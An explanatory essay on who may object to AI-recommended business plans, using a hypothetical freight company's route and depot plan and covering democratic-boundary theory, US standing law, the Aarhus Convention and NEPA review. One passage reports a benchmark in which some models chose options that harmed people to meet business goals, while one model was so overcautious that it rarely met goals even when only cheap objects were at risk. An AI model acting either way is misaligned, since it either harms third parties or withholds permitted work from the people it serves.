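# Who may object to an AI-recommended plan: the standing of workers, communities and other states

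## AI-recommended plans and the people who had no part in choosing them

Companies, public agencies and other organisations use AI systems to work out which sites to open or close, how to route vehicles and how to divide a budget. Given a goal and limits, the system compares possible courses of action and ranks one first. An AI-recommended plan is a course of action that an AI system drew up or ranked first for an organisation, whether or not a person then approved it. The operator is the organisation that uses the system and has the authority to adopt the plan.

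The consequences of an AI-recommended plan often fall on people outside the organisation that approves it, or on employees inside it who had no say. An affected third party is a person, group or state that bears consequences of the plan but has no part in approving it. Some of these parties have standing, a recognised entitlement to have their objection heard by a body that can act on it. Others can only write letters or protest. The question of who should have standing arose with factories, dams and motorways, long before AI. AI planning systems make it more pressing because they cut the time it takes to design a large reorganisation, while the people nearby still need just as long to find out how it would affect them.

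### Five plans for a freight company

A hypothetical freight company asks its AI planning system how to rearrange its network and receives five plans that all serve the same customers.

| Plan | What the company would do | Yearly cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| A | Close a depot (180 jobs), send 400 lorries a night through a district of 12,000 residents, and cool a new warehouse with water from a river that flows into another state | €50.0 million |
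| B | As A, but send the lorries round the district by motorway | €50.9 million |
| C | As A, but cool the warehouse with mains water | €51.4 million |
| D | As A, but keep the depot open | €53.0 million |
| E | Keep the present network | €55.0 million |

The system recommends Plan A, and one executive approves it. The depot's employees, the residents and the downstream state's government find out afterwards.

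### How a system arrives at a recommendation

*ORPilot* (Xie, 2026) describes an open-source system that turns a business problem into a mathematical one. A language model first interviews the business user, one question at a time, until it has an objective (what to minimise or maximise), the company's possible decisions, the constraints (limits that no plan may break) and a list of the data it needs. Once the user has supplied the data, other components compute missing figures, such as distances between sites, and write code for a solver, a program that searches for the best plan within the constraints. A last component explains the result to the user in plain English. The same party sets the goal and the limits, supplies the data and receives the result, and no step requires anyone to consult the company's neighbours.

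The solver looks for the plan *x* with the lowest cost to the operator, *C(x)*, among the plans that satisfy the constraints. The calculation omits *H(x)*, the harm to everyone else, unless the user includes it. Plan A costs the freight company €900,000 a year less than plan B, or €75 for each of the 12,000 residents. If quiet nights are worth more than €75 a year to the average resident, B is better for the company and district together, but the solver still ranks A first. *C(x)* does include the 180 lost jobs, as a saving on wages.

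An experiment on a real freight network has the same structure. In *LLM-Guided Transportation Hub Capacity Planning with Textual Business Inputs*, Liu and Dong (2026) had a language model decide how much capacity a carrier should lease at each of 13 hubs in Florida, Georgia and South Carolina. The objective was to minimize the carrier's cost, which consisted of the leases plus expected spending on transport and on penalties when freight exceeded capacity. The model also read 15 short notes on business conditions. Its plan cost $101.0 million, compared with $109.0 million for a plan that ignored the notes and $98.2 million for the best possible plan. Most of the gain came from leasing less at hubs that had become expensive. One note described new environmental rules near Savannah that had raised a hub's operating expenses roughly ninefold. Because the notes counted only through their effect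 on hub costs, penalties or demand, the rules could change the plan only by raising the carrier's costs, and the calculation took no other account of the people they protect.

Constraints protect outsiders more firmly, because a plan may not break them however much money it would save. In a sample task from *ConstraintBench* (2026), a test of how well language models solve planning problems, the model must find the cheapest set of parts centres for a chain of car dealers, but two of the centres may not both operate because of union jurisdiction. That rule is as binding as the capacity of a warehouse. But it applies only because someone who knew about it included it in the problem, and the freight company's planner may never have heard of the treaty that governs the river.

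A language model that weighs options by judgement can recognise a harm and still recommend the plan that causes it. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gave models of that year managerial choices between an option that met the business goal but hurt people and a safe option that fell short of it. GPT-4o chose the safe option in 44% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 chose it in 96%, but was so cautious that it met its goal in just 13% of cases where the only damage was to cheap, replaceable objects. When asked directly about harm, the models gave assessments that matched those of human judges. Newer models may strike the balance better. The experiment remains useful because it distinguishes failing to recognise a harm from ranking it below the target, and a resident looking at Plan A from outside could not tell which had happened.

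The advice behind such a judgement may also come only from inside the company. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model acts as chief executive and shifts money between business units after considering the views of four simulated officers, for finance, technology, operations and marketing. Each officer names a condition under which it would oppose the plan, but no one represents the workforce or the public. The five models scored between 79 and 93 for keeping within the rules and between 58 and 70 for judging how bold to be, so a plan can pass every check and still be poor by the company's own standards.

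That leaves the executive, who may defer too readily to the AI's recommendation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount contrary information. In one experiment it cites, 2,784 people annotating data with AI suggestions corrected wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort. Annotating data is very different from deciding whether to close a depot, but an executive would also need extra effort to find out how 400 lorries affect a district at night. Even an alert executive works for the company. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that company directors in common-law countries must act in the company's best interests, which the dominant interpretation equates with the interests of shareholders. Statutes in Britain, Canada, New Zealand and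 India give directors more room to consider employees, but employees can rarely enforce the duty themselves.

### Decisions about individuals and plans for organisations

A bank that refuses a loan on an AI system's advice makes an individual decision. If the applicant's file contains an error, the bank can correct it and change the outcome for that applicant alone. Plan A contains no decision about any particular resident. A resident can lose sleep even if the data on file is accurate, or if there is no file at all. The resident needs a different route for the lorries, and that changes the plan for everybody.

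One event can involve both kinds of decision. *Meta employees who sought leave were tagged by AI for mass lay-offs* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports on a California lawsuit alleging that Meta used AI tools and activity-monitoring data to choose whom to lay off, and that the tools tagged employees who had sought leave. Meta says its workforce decisions are "made by people", according to *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave* (Tilo, 2026). The two sides disagree about how employees were selected. A former employee who wins may get compensation, but that would not change the number of jobs the company chose to cut, which is the decision comparable to the depot closure.

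Researchers on participatory AI, who study how to bring people into the design of AI systems, make a related distinction. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) calls people primary stakeholders when a system clearly and directly affects them, such as the parents and social workers whom designers consult about child-welfare algorithms. Secondary stakeholders, such as the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI, influence AI systems and are affected by them but have no direct contract with one. An older tradition, value-sensitive design, uses the term indirect stakeholders for people whom a system can affect without their ever interacting with it. The 12,000 residents fit these categories awkwardly. They have no relationship with the planning system, which makes them secondary, yet the lorries pass directly under their windows. How directly people deal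 with the software is a poor guide to how much harm they suffer, and courts apply their own tests to decide who may sue.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, describes this division in terms of alignment, the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it. A system can be well aligned relative to the people who build, use or profit from it and badly aligned relative to the people it affects. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, go further and count an assistant as misaligned if it disproportionately favours its user at society's expense. By that standard, the freight company's system could follow its instructions perfectly and still be misaligned, though neither account settles who may stop the lorries.

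### The scale of powers

The powers that an objector may have run from weak to strong:

1. **To be told.** The company informs the residents of the night route before the lorries start.
2. **To comment.** The residents send in their views, and the company must hear them but may then proceed unchanged. Consultation combines this power with the first: a duty to inform people and hear them before deciding.
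3. **To complain.** A resident takes a grievance to a body that must deal with it, such as an ombudsman or a court.
4. **To obtain reasons.** The company must explain why it preferred A to B, and the €900,000 comes to light.
5. **To suspend.** The objector can bring about a temporary stop, until the company completes a study or a court decides the dispute.
6. **To veto.** The objector blocks the plan, whatever the company decides. A consent requirement, under which a plan may go ahead only if a named group agrees, gives that group a veto.

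The steps are less distinct in practice. A right to complain does little for people who never learned of the plan, and a suspension can have the effect of a veto if the company's option on the warehouse site expires in the meantime. A veto may also cover only one element of the plan, such as the river water. Ajmani and colleagues rank their own ideals from being informed, through consent, to agency (a real capacity to shape the outcome), and hold that each requires the ones below it. They interviewed only twelve people, but it is hard to dispute that consent and agency depend on being informed.

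Public descriptions of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, seldom explain how a person could challenge what an agent does. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 research papers, technical documents and governance texts. Thirty clearly showed effects on third parties, but only one clearly showed how a person could challenge an action and have it reviewed. That document was a general proposal for contestable AI and did not describe a running agent. The findings are limited because one researcher did the main coding and the sample favoured detailed documents. Operators may also have procedures they do not publish, although residents could not use these.

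### Reasons for and against standing

In 2017 Boston's public schools adopted a timetable that an algorithm from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had produced. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), an essay by the law professor Ellen Goodman, describes the plan and the reaction to it. The plan changed 84% of school start times, moving some from 9:30 to 7:15 in the morning. The district had reached about 10,000 people through meetings and other outreach, but had not made clear how each family's day would change. More than 8,000 people signed a petition. Within weeks the superintendent withdrew the plan, writing that it had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended, as GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017) reported. The parents had no formal veto but, unlike the freight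 company's neighbours, they had a mayor who needed votes.

The economic argument for standing starts from externalities, the harms a decision imposes on people who had no part in it. Liability can make the operator pay afterwards, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a harmful act by an AI agent may have many joint causes, which makes it hard to trace. The democratic argument is that how much sleep to trade for how much money is a question of values, and people who must live with the answer have a claim to help decide it. Those people also have local knowledge. Boston's civil-rights groups objected that poorer households had the least flexibility to adapt, a fact about working lives that a fair distribution of start times did not reflect.

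Objections can also correct errors while a plan is still easy to change. Two of the Boston researchers later worked with San Francisco's school district, where officials explored thousands of near-optimal timetables instead of receiving one recommendation. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, by Arthur Delarue, Zhen Lian and Sebastien Martin, reports that the district rescheduled all 133 schools in 2021 and saves over $5 million a year. In a survey of nearly 28,000 families and staff, a majority approved, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025). Because officials did the exploring, the case supports examining alternatives early more than it supports giving objectors the power to block a plan.

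The plainest objection to standing is delay. Each year that a suspension keeps the freight company on Plan E costs it €5 million more than Plan A would. Vetoes add the problem of hold-outs. If the downstream state could forbid the use of river water, the company would pay up to €1.4 million a year for permission, because switching to Plan C would cost that much, and the state could demand nearly all of it even if the pumping did little harm. Objectors may also represent few people besides themselves. The Boston team noticed that most critics at the decisive meeting came from wealthier parts of the city. When the plan was withdrawn, the district lost up to $15 million in savings and a timetable that would have given about 54% of students in every major racial and ethnic group a start between 8 and 9. Finally, regulators already act for the public, with expertise and a duty to weigh all sides,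 and a separate right to object lets those who lost before the regulator argue the same case again. That argument depends on how far a regulator's remit extends, and the labour inspectorate that looks into the depot closure will have no authority over lorry noise or a river in another state.

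## Tests for who counts as affected

The freight company could not hold a vote to settle who should have a say over Plan A, because somebody would first have to decide who may vote. Political philosophers call this the boundary problem. Most democracies inherit the answer that the citizens of a territory decide, but that answer leaves out a state downstream and gives little guidance on decisions inside a company. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, defines the two leading alternatives. The all-affected principle gives a say to all and only the people a decision affects, while the all-subjected principle gives it to all and only those subject to the decision.

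### The all-affected principle

The political scientist Robert Dahl thought the all-affected principle was very likely the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find, but he also listed its awkward results. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) recounts them. People who pay more tax could demand a bigger voice, since tax decisions affect them more. A Latin American friend of Dahl's suggested, half seriously, that his people should take part in US elections because the results mattered so much to them.

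*Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (Goodin, 2007) identifies a deeper problem, which the freight company's five plans illustrate. The decision affects the residents along the night route if the company adopts Plan A, but not if it keeps its present network. So nobody can tell whether the residents are entitled to take part in the choice until it has been made. Goodin therefore rejects the test that admits only those whom a decision actually affects. He would instead admit everyone whose position would change from the status quo under at least one possible outcome. That brings in the depot workers, the district, the downstream state and the households beside the motorway that the lorries would use under Plan B.

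Somebody also chose which options to consider, and a different choice could have affected almost anybody. Taken to its conclusion, the principle that everyone affected should have a vote means giving "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". An AI planning system speeds up this expansion because it may compare thousands of candidate plans where a manager would compare five, and most streets in the region will lie on some candidate route.

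Goodin accepts that a worldwide vote is impossible and suggests, as the next best option, international law that would compensate people for the effects of others' decisions. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* treats his expansive reading as the only coherent one and concludes that the principle therefore cannot serve its original purpose of drawing boundaries.

Defenders of the principle have narrowed it. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, say that any full version must specify which interests count and whether a decision's effects on them must be actual, probable or only possible. Mark Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, counts only essential interests in self-development and self-determination. A job plausibly qualifies, but a slightly longer drive to work does not. Years of broken sleep probably qualify, though Warren's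 wording is open to dispute.

Fung and Gray also allow for influence without a vote, such as through a right to speak at a council meeting, a trade union, or a duty on decision-makers to review how their choices affect others. In its most modest use, the principle serves as an alarm. If a decision harms people's important interests and they have no influence over it, something may be wrong and somebody should look into it. This version withstands Goodin's argument best because it does not need an exact boundary around who is affected. It is also weaker, because it leaves open what the people concerned may then demand.

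Miller's *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* argues that we cannot settle who decides without also settling which issues they decide and where the decision applies. This is useful for Plan A because the residents have a strong claim over the night route and almost none over the depot. The planning system combined jobs, lorries and river water in one ranking, but Plans B, C and D show that the company can change each element separately. If each were decided separately, the group of people affected by each decision would be smaller and clearer.

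### The all-subjected principle

Governments have a special power to command people and use force if they disobey. Under the all-subjected principle, those who live under that power are owed a share in controlling it. The company can keep the residents awake, but it has no such power over them. Its employees come closer to being subjects, because it directs their work and can dismiss them. Its authority still differs from a state's, since workers may leave.

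Goodin objects that the principle leaves out people with an obvious stake. A government's fishing quota binds only that country's fishermen, yet it changes the catch of every foreign boat working the same stock. The downstream state is in the same position as those boats. The principle can also admit more people than its supporters expect, since some laws bind foreigners in other countries. Andrić (2020) uses cases to argue that inclusion should not depend on whether a decision legally binds or coerces someone.

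In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) reconstruct the most credible version of the all-subjected principle and still find serious difficulties with it. They suggest treating it as a subset of the all-affected principle, which would have to supplement it anyway. On that view, an employee has a stronger claim because they are subject to the company, but an affected neighbour still has a claim too.

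### Injury, causation and redressability

US federal courts apply a strict test for who may sue. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court held that claimants must show (1) that they in particular have suffered, or will imminently suffer, a concrete harm, (2) that the defendant's conduct is the cause, and (3) that a ruling in their favour is likely to remedy the harm (redressability).

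The wildlife group in that case objected to a rule that freed federal agencies from consulting the Interior Department about endangered species when they supported projects abroad. Two of its members had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka to see the habitats of threatened animals and hoped to return some day. The Court held that hoping to return, with no date set, did not show an imminent injury. Four justices added that a ruling might not help the animals, partly because American money paid for only a small share of the projects.

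The same judgment relaxes the test for people to whom a statute gives a procedural right, such as a right to have an agency study a project's effects before approving it. Someone living next to the site of a proposed dam may sue over a missing environmental study even if they cannot prove that the study would have changed the decision, and even if the dam is years from completion. Someone living at the other end of the country may not sue, because they have no concrete interest that the procedure protects.

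This exception would greatly help the freight company's neighbours, who cannot prove that the company would have chosen Plan B if it had studied the noise. Under the relaxed test, they would not have to. But the exception applies only if a statute requires a study, and a private company can often change its lorry routes without doing one.

### Rules that admit associations, and rules that admit anyone

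An association can often sue where its members would struggle to. In the United States, it may do so if its members could have sued in their own right, the interests at stake fit its purpose, and the case does not require individual members to take part. A dispute over a plan suits the last condition because the residents' complaint about the route does not depend on the details of any one resident's case.

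The Aarhus Convention is a 1998 treaty on environmental decisions whose parties include the European Union and most European states. Article 9 requires a review procedure before a court or similar body for decisions such as permits for large industrial sites. The procedure is open to people with a sufficient interest or, in countries that prefer a stricter test, to people who say that the decision impairs their rights. Environmental organisations that meet the requirements of national law qualify automatically, so they need not find an injured member. The article also requires procedures for challenging breaches of environmental law by private companies and public authorities, but lets each country set criteria for who may use them. The treaty forbids discrimination by citizenship or residence, which matters to people who fish downstream in another state.

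The treaty is limited to environmental matters, so it does not apply to the loss of 180 jobs. A new warehouse may also be too small to need the kind of permit the treaty covers.

Some legal systems drop the requirement of a personal interest for certain subjects. Lawyers call such a case an *actio popularis*, a suit that a member of the public brings on the public's behalf. Portuguese citizens may bring one to protect public health, the environment or the quality of life, among other interests. Complaints to regulators can be just as open. Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets any person with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. Open rules remove the need to find a victim, but the objector must still point to a law that the plan breaks, so they don't help anyone challenge Plan A if it is lawful.

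### Harm without an identifiable victim

Suppose the night traffic causes three extra heart attacks a year among the 12,000 residents. Each resident's added risk is 1 in 4,000, and nobody will ever know which three people would otherwise have stayed well. American law deals badly with this kind of harm. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to assume that an organisation with about 700,000 members must include somebody whom the disputed forestry rules would harm, and required the organisation to identify such a member. The residents could still sue over the noise, which each of them can hear, but the noise is a less serious harm than the heart attacks. A planning system that recalculates its routes every week makes it even harder to sue, because residents of a given street could not show that the lorries would return.

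Harm can also be spread too thinly for anyone to act. Even if the noise costs the district more in total than the company saves, a resident who loses €100 a year would not risk tens of thousands of euros in legal costs over it.

The residents also cannot rely on data protection law, which in Europe is the most developed source of rights against algorithms. It protects data subjects, the identifiable living people to whom personal data relate, but a routing program can work from road speeds and fuel prices alone. *Developing a Framework for Collective Data Rights* (Tennison, 2024) describes a real case very like Plan A, in which satellite navigation services use aggregate traffic data to send drivers through residential streets, exposing people who may never have used the service to pollution and danger.

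Tennison's organisation, Connected by Data, commissioned the law firm and consultancy AWO to work out what British law offers people in this position. AWO analysed three invented scenarios in which the people harmed are not data subjects.

| Scenario | Who could bring a challenge | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Police use past crime statistics to allocate patrols, which increases stop and search in neighbourhoods they already over-police | Individuals and local groups, by asking a court to review the decision | A three-month time limit, costs of at least £20,000 to £30,000, and no damages |
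| A train company sets surge prices by algorithm | Any one passenger, on behalf of all who do not opt out | Passengers do not know what a normal price would be |
| A social media company's automatic filter removes legitimate posts | Perhaps organisations eligible to make a "super-complaint" to the regulator, Ofcom | Nobody yet knew which organisations would be eligible |

In the police scenario, the claimants have standing but little chance of success. They may not learn about the system in time, and the police could lawfully carry on after considering its unequal effects. The train passengers have a better chance because damages in competition cases cover the whole class of customers, which attracts investors willing to fund the case. The community could not prevent the system's introduction in any of the scenarios. Tennison's shorter account, *Does the law allow non data subjects to challenge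 algorithmic harms?*, reports AWO's general finding that people who are not data subjects have less protection, with gaps where the harm is indirect and diffuse. These are lawyers' predictions about invented facts, and a court might decide differently, though the obstacles of cost and ignorance are less speculative.

### An organisation against a biased algorithm

A comparative study shows how much an organisation's chances of joining a member's case depend on the country. In *Case 6*, Zußner (2026) and legal scholars covering nine other countries and the European Union considered an invented government that uses a data-mining algorithm to find benefit fraud. The algorithm flags a Mr Capone, who cannot prove that he was unemployed, and the government demands repayment and a penalty. He belongs to an organisation for unemployed people, which wants to join his case and show that the algorithm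 discriminates against foreigners.

The contributors thought the organisation would have standing, or probably would, in the United States, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. They thought it would have none in Germany, Estonia or China, and that British judges would probably deny it standing. It could arguably intervene before the EU's own courts, but only to support arguments Mr Capone had already made.

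German administrative courts generally admit a third party only if the judgment would alter that party's own legal position, with exceptions in a few fields such as environmental law. Dutch courts admit an organisation that has legal personality, pursues the interest at stake under its statutes, and does real work for that interest beyond bringing lawsuits. The Dutch contributors add that an organisation may be better placed than Mr Capone to prove discrimination, because the main evidence is the proportion of foreigners among all those flagged. The same reasoning applies to a residents' association that wants to prove a rise in heart disease.

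Having standing would not guarantee success. A German court would uphold the repayment order regardless of how the algorithm had selected Mr Capone, because he cannot show that he was entitled to the money. In Spain, the organisation could join the case but would probably not get to see how the algorithm worked.

*Legal Standing in Algorithmic Harm Cases* (Iwan-Sojka, 2025) compares Dutch and Australian challenges to systems that searched for welfare fraud or overpayment. The Dutch system, SyRI, linked government records to produce risk reports on individuals, mostly in poorer districts, and did not tell people when it had reported them. In 2020 a court in The Hague allowed several organisations to sue but not two citizens, who could not show that SyRI had processed their data. They lacked this evidence because of the secrecy they were challenging. The court ruled for the organisations, holding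 that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life.

The victims of Australia's Robodebt scheme knew they were affected because the government had sent them demands for money. Six people led a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, and a law firm agreed to charge a fee only if it won. The Australians sought money, while the Dutch organisations sought to remove a system, so who may sue also shapes what a lawsuit can achieve. People on a night lorry route also know that the plan affects them, but they have no letter that names them.

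### Who speaks for a group

Lawmakers have begun to refer directly to affected groups in AI rules. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2025) catalogues how American and European laws and proposals describe these groups. Some refer to civil society organisations, others to "impacted groups" or outside parties in general, and a few single out marginalised communities.

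Who counts as affected depends on a rule's wording. Draft Californian rules suggested that a business could consult some of the consumers whose personal information it wanted to process, which would exclude residents along the lorry route. It could also consult organisations that represent consumers' "or others' interests", which might include them. Colorado's law on facial recognition by public bodies is unusually exact. A neighbourhood counts as disproportionately impacted if more than 40% of its households have low incomes, belong to a minority or spend over 30% of their income on housing, and a state agency can add other communities on grounds such as a history of racist policies. An outsider can check such a rule, but it measures disadvantage rather than the effect of a particular decision, so a prosperous district with 400 lorries a night would not qualify.

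Most of these laws only encourage consultation, with phrases such as "where appropriate", and Kaminski and Malgieri know of none that obliges a company or agency to follow the advice it receives. Almost none defines what it means to represent a group, so the choice of representatives falls largely to the organisation under scrutiny, which has an incentive to pick agreeable ones. If the government chooses instead, the community loses the power to pick its own. The people consulted from a disadvantaged group are also often its most privileged members, a problem known as elite capture. The wealthier critics of Boston's school timetable had a similar advantage.

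The proposed remedies are only partial. One proposal would select community members much as courts select jurors, which stops the loudest people from appointing themselves but may produce representatives with little time or knowledge. The Danish Institute for Human Rights recommends plotting each group's influence over a project against the project's impact on it, to show which people are heavily affected but have little influence. Both require money for training, travel and expert advice, which the surveyed laws do not explicitly provide.

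How representative a spokesperson must be depends on what they are asking for. A resident who asks a judge to enforce an existing noise limit doesn't need a mandate from anyone, because the limit is already law. A residents' association that drops its objection in return for €500,000 is bargaining on behalf of people who may have preferred quiet to any amount of money. Tennison makes a similar distinction based on timing. Decisions made before a system goes into use call for consultation with the whole community, while afterwards the barriers should be low enough for small, poorly funded groups to act on harm they discover.

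### Proposals for collective rights

Tennison proposes giving communities collective rights over data and algorithms that affect them, whether or not the data are about them. These collective data rights would let communities influence a system's design, learn how it works, and get independent review and redress after it causes harm. She considers it highly feasible to require organisations to consult affected people during an impact assessment, since many already regard this as good practice, but much less feasible to give communities control over data.

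She also sees a weakness in requiring community consent. If lawmakers copied the exceptions in data protection law, which allow processing without consent for a public task, a legal obligation or a legitimate interest, all three of AWO's scenarios would arguably be exempt from the consent requirement. The freight company, for example, would certainly claim a legitimate interest in saving €5 million a year.

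The legal scholar Asaf Lubin objects that collective rights could create "unjust collectives" in which majorities override minorities. Tennison replies that data systems already tend to work best for the majority, and that the new rights are meant to help the people those systems serve badly. Her reply explains why minorities need the rights, but not how to settle a conflict between two affected groups, such as when residents win a switch to Plan B and the lorries are rerouted past other people's homes.

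Kaminski and Malgieri propose a group right to contest AI. Some laws already let individuals challenge an automated decision about themselves. The new right would let a neighbourhood, community or other group challenge a system by showing that it discriminates against them or otherwise harms them. A successful challenge by one representative could require new decisions for everyone in the same position. Alternatively, regulators could count individual challenges. Once the number passed a threshold, the operator would have to repeat its risk assessment, notify the regulator and perhaps redesign the system. At a higher threshold, the regulator could withdraw the system from use. A lack of challenges would not count as approval, since the people worst affected may be the least able to complain.

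The proposal fits harm that is spread over many people better than any of the existing tests. It also has clear drawbacks, several of which the two scholars acknowledge: small companies may struggle to comply, affected groups may exhaust themselves in endless consultations, and well-funded groups may capture the process. A threshold also requires an estimate of how many people the system affects, which is the question it was supposed to avoid. For AI-recommended plans, the right would have to cover the plan as well as the software. Withdrawing the planning system would not stop the lorries, because the company could keep Plan A and say that its executive now preferred it.

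### The workers, the residents and the downstream state

The three parties to the freight company's plan fare very differently under these rules.

| Test | Depot workers | Residents on the route | Downstream state |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-affected principle (Goodin's version) | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted, with almost everyone else |
| All-subjected principle | Arguably admitted, as employees under the company's direction | Excluded | Excluded |
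| *Lujan* | Admitted for the loss of their jobs | Admitted for noise, but hardly for a statistical risk of illness | Admitted only with evidence of imminent harm to its own interests |
| Aarhus Convention, Article 9 | Excluded as far as jobs are concerned | Admitted if the plan needs a permit within the treaty's scope, or breaks environmental law and they meet national criteria | Its residents and environmental groups may qualify |
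| Data protection law | Admitted only if the company used their personal data | Excluded if the system used only traffic and cost data | Excluded |
| Portuguese-style popular action | Citizens admitted over the lorries or the river, but not over jobs as such | Citizens admitted | Excluded, since the right belongs to citizens and certain organisations |
| Proposed group right to contest AI | Admitted if they can show harm as a group | Admitted on the same condition | Unclear, since the proposal concerns communities and not governments |

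The depot workers bear the largest loss per person, but the rules most generous to outsiders protect the environment and public health rather than jobs. A court would hear the workers under *Lujan*, but closing a depot is usually lawful, so they would need labour law to give them a right they could enforce. The downstream government can seldom achieve much by suing in the company's home courts, and would more naturally take up the matter with the other government.

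## Impact assessment and public comment before a plan is approved

Under *Lujan*, someone who lives beside a proposed dam may go to court over a missing environmental study. Such a study is an impact assessment, a written account of a plan's likely effects made before the decision. Impact assessments help affected third parties because somebody must describe the harm while the plan is still easy to change. Anyone can usually submit a comment too, even if a court would not give them standing.

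Most procedures for impact assessment and public comment derive from the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970. Legislators around the world have copied it, and so have researchers who want organisations to assess their algorithms.

### How a review under NEPA works

NEPA binds federal agencies. A private company usually encounters it only when it needs a federal agency's money or permission, and the agency must then study the project before deciding.

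| Stage | What the agency does | What an objector can do |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Judges whether the project is likely to have significant environmental effects | Argue that the agency has wrongly exempted the project |
| Scoping | Announces the study and settles which effects and alternatives it will cover | Propose effects, alternatives and evidence |
| Draft statement | Publishes its provisional findings | Point out errors and omissions |
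| Final statement | Answers the comments and revises the study | Check whether the answers deal with the objection |
| Decision | Approves or refuses the project and gives reasons | Decide whether to sue |
| Judicial review | Defends its decision in court | Argue that the study or the reasons were inadequate |

*The Public Health and Welfare*, the part of the US Code that contains NEPA, requires a full environmental impact statement when an agency's action has a reasonably foreseeable significant effect on the human environment. If the effect is insignificant or unknown, the agency writes a shorter environmental assessment, which ends either in a finding of no significant impact or in a decision to prepare the full statement. Agencies may skip both documents for categorical exclusions, which are types of action they have already listed as harmless. A statement may be up to 150 pages long,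 or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project, and the agency normally has two years to finish it. The project's sponsor may write the statement under the agency's supervision, but the agency must evaluate it independently and take responsibility for it.

An objector needs to send a specific comment in time. *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004) arose from a plan to let Mexican lorries operate in the United States. The Supreme Court refused to consider the objectors' complaint that the agency had neglected alternatives, because they had not proposed any during the comment period. For certain large infrastructure projects, the US Code allows only someone who commented during the review to sue over the review. Somebody's comment must also have raised the issue in enough detail to alert the agency, and the lawsuit must begin within two years of the published approval. The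 law makes an exception if the agency gave no reasonable opportunity to comment. Agencies don't count comments as votes, so one accurate objection to a noise calculation can have more effect than a thousand identical letters.

Much of this procedure came from regulations by the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, which told every agency to publish a draft and answer the comments on it. O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Latham & Watkins, report that the Trump administration repealed those regulations with an interim rule in early 2025 and a final one in January 2026. The statute expressly requires agencies to invite public comment only when they announce a full statement. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, report that the Council's new guidance urges agencies to seek public comment only where the law demands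 it. The Interior Department also created an optional procedure for energy projects that allows just 28 days for a full statement. Whether the neighbours see a draft now depends largely on each agency's rules. Under general administrative law, a court can still set aside a decision that ignores an important aspect of the problem.

NEPA does not require an agency to choose the less harmful plan. An agency that has honestly described the damage may decide that the benefits outweigh it. On the scale of powers, objectors can therefore comment, obtain reasons and often cause some delay, but they cannot veto the plan. California's environmental review law goes further. It directs public agencies not to approve a project with significant environmental effects if a feasible alternative or precaution would substantially reduce them. If night noise counted as significant, a California agency would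 struggle to call Plan B infeasible, because it costs less than 2% more than Plan A.

### The Supreme Court's ruling on the Utah railway

The leading case on how closely judges may examine these studies is the US Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). Seven Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to connect the Uinta Basin to the national network, so that trains could carry the basin's crude oil to refineries on the Gulf Coast. The federal Surface Transportation Board published a draft impact statement in October 2020, held six public meetings and received more than 1,900 comments. In its final statement, which exceeded 3,600 pages, the Board noted that the line could increase drilling in Utah and refining on the coast, but it did not fully analyse those effects. It approved the railway in December 2021.

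A county in Colorado and several environmental groups sued. In 2023 a federal appeals court agreed that the Board should have examined the drilling and refining more closely, and it cancelled both the study and the approval. On May 29, 2025, the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0.

Justice Kavanaugh, writing for a majority of five justices, told judges to give agencies "substantial deference". An agency may decide how much detail to include, which alternatives are feasible and how far to trace indirect effects, and judges should accept any choice within a broad range of reasonable ones. He added that a faulty study does not necessarily justify cancelling the approval, at least unless there is reason to believe the agency might have refused the project after a better study. The dam's neighbour can still bring a case without evidence that a better study might have led to refusal, but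 may now need that evidence to have the approval cancelled.

The Court also held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, meaning those at another time or place, even if the first project makes them foreseeable. Part of its reasoning was that the Board approves railways and has no power over oil wells or refineries. Distant effects of the project itself may still belong in the study, such as harm to fish many miles downstream when the project pollutes a river. Three justices agreed with the result on narrower grounds. As Kranz and Perls explain, Justice Sotomayor reasoned that the Board could not lawfully have rejected the railway because of its cargo, so it did not have to study the cargo's consequences.

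The majority's main policy argument was that NEPA review delays projects. It said that opponents used NEPA to obstruct projects that broke no environmental law, including wind and solar farms, and that agencies wrote ever longer studies to protect themselves from lawsuits. The railway was an example, since construction had not begun three and a half years after the Board approved it. The Court assumed that other agencies would examine the drilling and refining when those projects came up for approval, but Kranz and Perls point out that Congress and the agencies may exempt more of those projects from review. They also warn that cutting public comment could prolong disputes, because people who cannot comment may sue or find other ways to resist.

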